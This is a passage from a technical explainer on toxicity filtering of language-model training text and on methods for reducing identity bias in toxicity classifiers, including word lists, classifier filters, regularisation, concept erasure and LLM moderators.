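| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Difference | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) |

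The list removed one page in 13 but a fifth of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This is to be expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

The team used a program to sort a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. Pornography therefore does not explain most of the removals, though the other 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, since a cluster about politics can include racist pages.

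The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated the PMI between each one and removal by the list. Mentions of sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a hand check of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. With a sample this small, the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower. Most of the checked pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed many pages of ordinary writing about gay life.

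Removal rates differed even more between dialects. The team estimated each page's dialect with the same kind of program that Sap's team had used on tweets:

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's 365 million pages were in African American English (AAE). The word list did not cause most of this scarcity. If those pages are the 58% of AAE pages that survived the list, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, or 0.11% of the total, and the list removed about 185,000 of them. Either AAE was already rare on the pages that reached this step, or the program used to identify it, which was trained on tweets, failed to recognise it on web pages.

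Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. They expect models trained on C4 to work less well on text by and about people with minority identities, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list.

### Abuse without listed words

The list also misses pages that express abuse in ordinary language. For example, the template sentence "Muslim people are gross and universally terrible" contains no slur or swear word. Innuendo and condescension are even harder to catch with a list, because most of the words they use are harmless in other contexts.

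*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) reports that 0.6% of the documents in C4, or about 2 million of its 365 million pages, score at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, even though none of them should contain a listed word. The share in GPT-2's training text is 4.3%, so the list probably removes much explicit toxicity, although the two corpora also draw on different websites. Some of the 2 million pages will be false positives, because Perspective also has problems with identity terms.

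### Filtering with a classifier

The main alternative is to score each page with a toxicity classifier and drop the pages that score above a threshold. A classifier can use context, so in principle it can keep a medical page that contains the word "sex" and drop a racist page that contains no slurs. But the classifier's own unintended bias also affects which pages are kept for training.

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models on C4 and on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the pages. They prompted each model with the beginnings of real web texts and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. For harmless prompts, filtering reduced the share with at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic from 44% to 17%. Human raters also found the filtered model's output less toxic.

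However, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the filtered model's outputs that Perspective still flagged, compared with 4.1% of the standard model's flagged outputs. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

The share of flagged outputs that contain "gay" can rise even if the filtered model writes no more about gay people than the standard model does. Suppose the standard model produces 1,000 flagged outputs, 41 of which contain "gay". If filtering eliminates most of the others but leaves those 41, they make up 30% of the roughly 136 that remain. As real toxicity becomes rarer, the classifier's mistakes make up a larger share of what it flags. A developer who kept filtering until the toxicity score reached zero would increasingly be removing harmless mentions of gay people.

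Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for some groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in AAE than for tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier's bias against AAE had thus reduced what the language model learned about the dialect.

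The strictest filter also greatly reduced the model's general performance. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%, while a model less than a third the size, trained on unfiltered data, scored 41.9%. With a threshold of 0.2, which kept 85% of the pages, accuracy was 48.5%.

### Word lists and classifiers compared

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied two word lists and three classifiers to the same text from an August 2024 copy of the web. They looked up the people named in the text and counted how many mentions of them each filter would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

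| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Shutterstock's list removed the most people, and it removed women nearly twice as often as men from the same background. Two of the classifiers had a larger relative gap between women and men but removed far fewer people overall. These filters dropped single sentences, so C4's rule of dropping whole pages would have removed more.

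Pornography accounts for part of the gender gap. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among their most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Other matches look accidental. The five most frequent matches from Shutterstock's list include "dick", which is also a man's name, and the five from the HateBase list include "married to".

The choice of classifier also affects which sentences are removed. Only 36% of the sentences flagged by the fastText classifier were also flagged by profanity-check. Quality filters can't replace harm filters, because they select text by its resemblance to a reference source, not by whether it is harmful. One that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept at least 90% of those the other filters had marked as harmful.

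Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, measured how filtering the training text affects the models. They trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text, then repeated the training after filtering the text with either a list of banned words or the classifier Detoxify. They replaced the removed text with clean text so that every model trained on the same amount. The table shows the results for a model with a billion parameters, as the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Two classifiers scored the continuations.

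| Training text | Scored by Detoxify | Scored by ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Filtered with the word list | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Filtered with Detoxify | 35.7% | 41.0% |

The classifier did better than the word list on both measures. The first column exaggerates the difference because Detoxify both filtered the training text and scored the results. In the second column, scored by a different classifier trained to detect implicit abuse, the word list achieved about 70% of Detoxify's improvement. Neither filter had much effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text. A word list is therefore a reasonably effective way to make a model less toxic. The stronger objection is that it discards harmless text, a loss the table does not measure.

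Coalson and colleagues also tested a method that keeps all the training text. It estimates which tokens contribute most to toxic output, then penalises the model for predicting them. Although it targeted only 2% of the tokens, it reduced the Detoxify figure to 6.5%. Unlike either filter, it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Removing toxic sentences from a small corpus

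Less toxic output does not necessarily mean fewer stereotypes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested whether removing toxic text also reduces stereotyping. Training a model like BERT takes over 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used one that takes about 30. They trained it on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words from sources that include speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Despite these sources, classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. The team read 200 of these sentences and found that the vast majority were labelled correctly.

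They measured bias with two standard sets of sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which record how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. A model with no preference scores 50. The team trained the model on the original corpus and on three altered versions:

| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped all toxic sentences | clearly lower | slightly worse |
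| Dropped as many non-toxic sentences | did not fall as much | slightly worse |
| Had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences | slightly lower | slightly better |

The second version, which dropped non-toxic sentences, is an important comparison because any deletion leaves the model with less to learn from, and weaker models tended to show less bias in this team's tests. Dropping non-toxic sentences reduced ability as much as dropping toxic ones but did not reduce bias as much, so the improvement came from removing toxic text rather than from having less text. The rewritten version helped surprisingly little, perhaps because Llama 3.3, the language model that did the rewriting, introduced its own biases.

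This result supports removing toxic text, but not using a word list to find it. The program dropped only the sentences that classifiers chose. C4's rule would have dropped every text with a listed word, including harmless ones, and kept abuse that used none. The experiment did not include a version filtered with a word list, so it does not show how much of the benefit such a list can provide.

The model was also very small, and the team recommends confirming such findings on larger models. To check the effect of chance, the team repeated a different experiment, which balanced male and female terms, from several random starting points.

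### What newer corpora use

Word lists remain common. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) counts keyword matching and lists of blocked websites among the most widely adopted ways to filter pretraining text. For many models, outsiders cannot tell whether developers used word lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. They found no mention of a filter for harmful content in the reports on DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several other models.

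Some recent projects still discard a whole document if it contains one listed word. The word list for *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, includes "zak", which can be an insult but usually means "bag". The model's developer acknowledges that the list is strict and contains ambiguous words, and plans to add other measures, such as automatic classification.

Many web corpora now filter by web address instead of by word. Arnett and colleagues report that the makers of FineWeb, a large open corpus, and of Llama 3's training data block websites on existing lists such as UT1. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes UT1 as mainly a tool for controlling internet access in schools, with about 3.7 million entries in its adult section. Blocking addresses keeps a medical page that mentions sex, but it does not remove racist comments on a news site. Arnett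 and colleagues warn that blocking pornography also removes text about LGBTQ people, though they cite the audit of C4, which tested a word list, not an address list.

Filters that block web addresses can still use word lists to choose them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocked 4.6 million domains and also scored each web address by the listed words in it, giving worse words more weight. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule that blocks an entire site if more than 0.5% of its pages contain banned expressions. The developers knew this would exclude many harmless sites, but accepted it to make their models less likely to behave harmfully.

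Other projects have replaced word lists with classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual language model, uses a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and drops the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. A fixed share is simple, but it doesn't adjust for how much toxic text each language has. If 1% of the documents in one language are toxic and 8% in another, the filter must drop many harmless documents in the first and keep many toxic ones in the second.

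These classifiers were trained partly on labels that Arnett and colleagues had produced for historical books and newspapers. A word list would work badly on such texts; in one newspaper collection, the team found that "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal. They instead had the language model Llama 3.1 rate two million passages for five kinds of abuse, such as racial or religious bias. Their instructions were designed to make the model judge a passage's meaning rather than react to particular words. They chose the model and refined the instructions using only 15 passages rated by people, which is very few for so many labels.

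A list can also serve as a quick first step before a classifier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this on text about dangerous biology. A program sends any document with at least two listed terms to a classifier, which keeps or drops it. The classifier therefore processes only a fraction of the corpus and can keep documents that use the terms innocently. If developers applied the method to abuse, it could keep pages about same-sex marriage that a list alone would remove, but it would still miss abuse without listed words, because those pages would never reach the classifier.

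Other researchers have gone back to removing parts of a text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares dropping whole documents with filtering out individual tokens that a classifier marked as medical. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. When unwanted material is spread this widely, filtering whole documents will either discard a lot of other text or let some of the material through. In this test, about half of what document filtering discarded was not medical. Filtering tokens could help less with abuse, which may be less scattered than medical vocabulary.

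## Methods that keep the words and change the training

Deleting a word removes information that a classifier could have used. Developers can instead leave identity terms in the training texts and change what the classifier learns from them. They can add examples, penalise the classifier for relying on certain words, or alter the numbers that represent each text in the model, but most of these methods still need a word list.

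### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues traced the bias in their Wikipedia classifier to a shortage of harmless comments with words such as "gay", so they added text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed was harmless. They had 1,000 passages labelled to check this, and 99.5% were harmless.

For each of the most skewed terms, they added passages until the term's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. If N comments contain a term, T of those are toxic, and a share p of all comments is toxic, the number of passages to add is

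T / p − N

By the earlier estimates, about 640 comments contain "gay" and 370 of those are toxic. Lowering the toxic share to p, or 9.6%, would take 370 / 0.096 − 640, or roughly 3,200, new harmless passages. That is about 70% of the 4,620 passages the team added for all terms together. The team also balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and a classifier given only long harmless passages could still learn that a short comment with "gay" is toxic.

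To test whether any extra text would reduce the bias, the team trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The false positive equality difference fell by 29% with the balanced passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The published totals are too large for 50 terms in one test, so they are probably sums over the ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. AUC on ordinary comments went from 0.960 to 0.959.

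The method takes little work because nobody has to label the new text, but developers need a word list to decide which terms to count and search for. Attanasio and colleagues note that the method has an unfair advantage in template tests when the templates contain the same terms for which developers added examples. Dixon and colleagues themselves hoped to find a method that did not need a set of identity terms.

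### Swapping one identity term for another

Swapping identity terms creates new training examples from existing ones. A program copies each comment, replaces its identity term with another and keeps the label. For example, "I am a gay man", labelled harmless, produces "I am a straight man" with the same label. Both words then appear in the same contexts with the same labels, so the classifier is less likely to treat them differently.

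Swapping identity terms can make a classifier treat them equally but still unfairly. In the Wikipedia data, about 38 comments contain "heterosexual", and only two or three of those are toxic. If a program swaps "gay" and "heterosexual" in both directions, each word appears in about 678 comments, some 373 of them toxic. The toxic share for "gay" falls slightly, from 58% to 55%, while the share for "heterosexual" rises from about 7% to 55%. A classifier could then wrongly flag harmless comments with either word. Swapping among many terms would weaken the effect, but the terms' common toxic share would still depend on how much abuse the original comments contained. Dixon's method avoids this because it lowers each term's toxic share to that of the whole dataset.

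This may help explain why swapping widened the gap in false positive rates in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Swapping also needs a more detailed list than deletion, because the program must know which terms can replace each other. If the program ignores context, it changes "a straight answer" to "a gay answer".

### Penalising reliance on listed words

Kennedy and colleagues leave the data alone and change what the classifier is trained to minimise. Their method, explanation regularisation, estimates how much each listed word contributes to a classification and penalises large contributions.

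To estimate the contribution of a word w in a text x, a program hides the word and records how much the classifier's score for hate falls. It repeats this with different neighbouring words, which a language model supplies, and takes the average:

φ(w) = average of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

Here s is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", before the classifier converts them into probabilities. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, then becomes

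L = L′ + α × (sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the text)

L′ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and α sets the strength of the new one. If hiding "Muslim" lowers the score by 1.5 on average, the extra penalty is 0.225 at α = 0.1 and 2.25 at α = 1. Because the change in score is squared, one large change adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total.

Varying the neighbouring words matters because "Muslim" can be harmless alone but hateful when combined with an insult. The average over different neighbours mostly captures the effect of the word itself, so the classifier can still learn from the combination. When the team skipped this step and used α = 0.1, accuracy on news articles was 89.4%, but F1 on Gab posts fell to 64.1%.

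With the full method, the results for BERT were as follows, averaged over ten runs:

| Version of BERT | Gab, F1 | Gab, news articles correctly passed | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, news articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 67.9% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 92.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 55.6% | 93.9% |
| α = 1.0 | 66.7% | 90.1% | 55.0% | 95.4% |

No single penalty strength gave the best result on both measures. The weaker penalty reduced the Gab classifier's false positives on news articles by about a quarter, and the stronger one reduced them by more than half. The changes in F1 are small enough to be due to chance.

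The stronger penalty may also have caused the classifier to wrongly flag more Gab posts. Its average precision and recall imply about 143 wrongly flagged posts, compared with 107 for the untreated classifier and 109 with the weaker penalty. As with word removal, fewer mistakes on newspaper text did not mean fewer mistakes on Gab, where the data came from.

Explanation regularisation needs a word list, and nearly all its benefit vanished when Attanasio and colleagues left the relevant terms off the list. Some of the effect does spread to unlisted words. In a ranking of words by their contribution to hate scores on Gab, the unlisted words "mosques" and "muhammad" fell 260 and 635 places, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. However, the method does not teach a classifier to follow an argument. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a post that reports an insult to several poor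 countries and then calls it the truth. A reader can only recognise the prejudice by connecting the two sentences.

### Making every word use more context

To avoid needing a word list, Attanasio and colleagues apply their penalty, entropy-based attention regularisation, to every word in the training texts. It encourages the classifier to interpret each word in a wider context.

In each layer, a model such as BERT updates its representation of a token by combining information from all the tokens in the text. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each token contributes. If nearly all the weight for "girl" is on "girl" itself, its new representation contains little about the rest of the sentence. The classifier may then treat "girl" the same way wherever it appears.

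Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. For token i, it is

H(i) = − sum over j of a(i, j) × log a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. The method averages the weights from the layer's parallel attention calculations, then rescales them with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each weight and divides by the total.

Take an invented text with two tokens, "Muslim" and "neighbour", and ignore the markers that BERT adds. Suppose that "Muslim" gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to "neighbour", while "neighbour" divides its attention equally:

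| Token | Original weights | After softmax | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.62 |
| neighbour | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |

With two tokens, 0.69 is the highest possible entropy. "Muslim" scores lower because it uses less context. Without the softmax step, its entropy would be only 0.33, so the step makes the penalty much less sensitive to differences in attention.

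The method averages the entropy of all tokens in each layer, adds up the layers and subtracts the total from the training loss:

L = L′ − α × (sum of the layers' average entropies)

Training therefore rewards wide attention as well as correct answers. But the classifier may still rely on identity terms, because a token can draw on the whole sentence and also have a large influence on the final decision.

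The team tested the method on the same three sets of tweets it had used to examine Kennedy's. AUC comes from template sentences and F1 from real tweets.

| Data and measure | Untreated BERT | Kennedy's method | Entropy-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny, subgroup AUC | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| English misogyny, BPSN AUC | 0.666 | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| English misogyny, F1 | 70.2% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
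| Italian misogyny, subgroup AUC | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.486 |
| Italian misogyny, F1 | 83.6% | 81.7% | 84.7% |
| English, many targets, subgroup AUC | 0.694 | 0.562 | 0.743 |
| English, many targets, F1 | 70.1% | 86.2% | 91.9% |

The English misogyny results are the most convincing, because bias fell for all 12 words in the templates without a drop in F1. Kennedy's method still did better on BPSN AUC. An older and simpler neural network also had a slightly higher F1 on the real tweets, at 71.6%, but it was no better than chance on the templates.

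In Italian, the method had the best F1 on real tweets of all the methods tested. The evidence on bias is weak, since subgroup AUC stayed below 0.5. F1 averaged over hateful and harmless templates was 40.6%, barely better than without treatment and worse than with Kennedy's method and a translated list.

The 91.9% in the last row is lower than the 93.6% a program would have scored by flagging every tweet, since 88% of those tweets were labelled hateful. On the template sentences, half of which were harmless, the average F1 for the two classes fell from 50.2% to 40.1%. The classifier had become better at ranking the sentences but flagged too many of the harmless ones.

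### The words used to measure bias

The entropy-based method needs no word list for training, but Attanasio and colleagues still used lists of identity terms to measure how well it reduced bias. If a classifier trained this way still flagged every harmless sentence containing "Tamilian", their tests would not reveal it, because the word is on none of the lists. The reported bias is an average over the listed words, so different lists could give a different result.

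In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) studied this problem in a related test. Researchers often measure bias in word vectors by comparing lists of "seed" words that each stand for a concept, such as female words and unpleasant words. The closer the vectors of the two lists, the stronger the measured association. They collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers reused earlier lists, and in five, the researchers wrote at least some of the lists by hand.

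They then measured how strongly six published lists of female words were associated with unpleasantness in word vectors trained on book reviews. One list contained words such as "woman", "she" and "her", another "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and another "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". All six gave similar results in reviews of romance novels. The results differed widely in reviews of history books and biographies, so picking another list could have changed a researcher's conclusion. The variation was similar in vectors trained on a large collection of news.

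Some lists were also biased themselves. One for "domestic work" included "mom", which builds in the stereotype that a researcher might want to measure. Others hardly separated the groups they were supposed to compare. For example, "Harris" and "Robinson" appeared in both a list of Black surnames and the matching list of white ones.

Antoniak and Mimno tested word vectors, so their figures don't directly measure bias in toxicity classifiers. But template tests have the same weakness. The 12 English words in the misogyny test all name women, and a classifier could do well on them while still making errors on sentences containing "nun" or "nanny". Testing with several lists from different authors would at least show whether a result depends on a particular list.

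### Erasing identity from a model's internal representations

Concept erasure changes the numbers in a model's internal representation of a text so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as gender, from them. The words stay in the text. Instead of supplying a word list, developers label each training text with the attribute of the person in it.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the numbers. Such a classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the representation of a text and w is the list of weights, they remove the part of x that the classifier uses:

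x′ = x − [ (w · x) / (w · w) ] × w

For example, if x is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w · x is 4 and w · w is 2, so x′ is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The classifier's sum is now 1 − 1 = 0, which gives no information about gender. Other combinations of the numbers may still reveal gender, so the team trains a new classifier on the altered representations and repeats the step. For BERT, they used 300 classifiers.

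Learned directions worked much better than directions chosen by hand. In a test on word vectors, removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" still left a linear classifier able to tell words associated with women from words associated with men 80.7% of the time. The figure was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. A classifier finds subtle markers of gender as well as the obvious ones that people can name.

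On the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, with every name and pronoun left in, INLP roughly halved BERT's gap in true positive rates between men and women, from 0.184 to 0.095. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated training with a single calculation. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at an attribute exactly when the average representation is the same for every group. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

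r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part associated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, only one direction needs to be removed.

LEACE reduced the gap on the biographies from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the team retrained the occupation classifier on the altered representations, accuracy recovered slightly to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158 because the classifier learned other ways to use the information that remained.

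Part of what remained is gender information that linear classifiers cannot use but more flexible ones can. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network still predicted it correctly 85% of the time. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in LEACE with four language models. Their method breaks the representations into 20 components and removes those that matter much more for gender than for occupation. It hid more gender information from a neural network with little loss of accuracy. But no method can hide gender completely if it preserves occupation, because occupation helps predict gender (a nurse, for example, is more likely to be a woman).

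He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when identity and the task label are associated, equalising the overall averages across identity groups must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave identity readable among texts with the same task label.

The invented nurses and surgeons from earlier show why. Of the 1,100 women, 82% are nurses, compared with 11% of the 900 men. Suppose that erasure has hidden gender within each occupation, so that male and female nurses have the same average representation n, and male and female surgeons the same average s. Then

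women's average − men's average = (0.82n + 0.18s) − (0.11n + 0.89s) = 0.71 × (n − s)

This difference is zero only if n equals s, in which case a linear classifier can no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons. He and colleagues tested their result on face photographs and chest X-rays, but the proof applies to any representation, including those of texts.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP lowered accuracy more when a tweet's dialect was more strongly associated with its label. They trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using equal numbers of tweets in AAE and Standard American English. When AAE tweets made up half of each category, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When they made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%, though it also cut the gap between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15. Abuse datasets have the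 same kind of association between group and label.

He and colleagues suggest equalising the averages separately for each task label. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE and revealed little more of the sensitive attribute within each diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea, training each gender classifier on people from one occupation.

Identity labels are easy to obtain for biographies, but for comments, people must record which groups each one mentions. A developer who labels the comments by searching for identity terms is using a word list again. Like word removal, erasure can hide whom a comment attacks. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, tested two older methods of altering word vectors on this task and found that bias in the vectors carries over into the classifier.

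### What the methods cost

The table lists what each training method requires and what a developer gives up by using it. The figures come from different datasets and measures, so readers cannot use them to rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Benefit in tests | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless examples | word list and harmless text | 29% less variation in false positives between terms | large gaps remain |
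| Swapping terms | word list with replacements | more consistent scores after a swap | can spread a high toxic rate to other terms |
| Explanation regularisation | word list | up to 12 points higher accuracy on news articles | probably more false positives on Gab at the stronger setting |
| Entropy-based regularisation | no list for training | lower bias on English templates with no loss of F1 | weak evidence in Italian, no control over which words it affects |
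| Concept erasure | identity label for each training text | gap between men and women roughly halved | 2 to 6 points of accuracy, neural networks can still recover gender |

If developers know which few groups their classifier treats badly, adding harmless examples is a sensible first step because it doesn't change the training program and is easy to check. The entropy-based method is more attractive when they cannot name the affected groups in advance.

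### Language models as moderators

Many websites can now give a general language model a written policy instead of training a classifier. Audits from 2026 suggest that such models handle plain identity terms better than older classifiers did, but still make mistakes that depend on the identity group.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four models on 421 template sentences, each used with seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they labelled correctly) above 95%. Much of their apparent bias against harmless sentences came from reclaimed slurs, which the full test set includes for only some of the groups. By contrast, all but one of the dedicated detectors in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people.

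The language models' larger problem was missing hate against women. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. A word-removal test that measures false positives would not detect these misses.

When a sentence attacked "women like you", a model's explanation might call it personal dislike of one individual, even though the model classified the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Hy4 showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. It also sometimes treated hostility to immigrants as a political opinion. The explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but they show that asking a model for reasons does not ensure that it applies the same standard to every group.

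Adding a written definition of hate speech did not fix this. The definition named sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. One model missed more hate against immigrants when given the definition, which did not mention them. Like a word list, a written policy may therefore leave a group less protected if it omits that group.

Models still struggle to judge reclaimed slurs, even with more detailed instructions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four specialised moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their justifications more than their answers. The study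 used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer models might respond better to instructions.

Neither experiment compared the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning would help. Over-flagging seems to persist outside short test sentences. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined guardrails, which check a language model's inputs and outputs, and pretraining filters. Both disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People shown the flagged texts would have kept 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail and 88.5% of those flagged by a filter.
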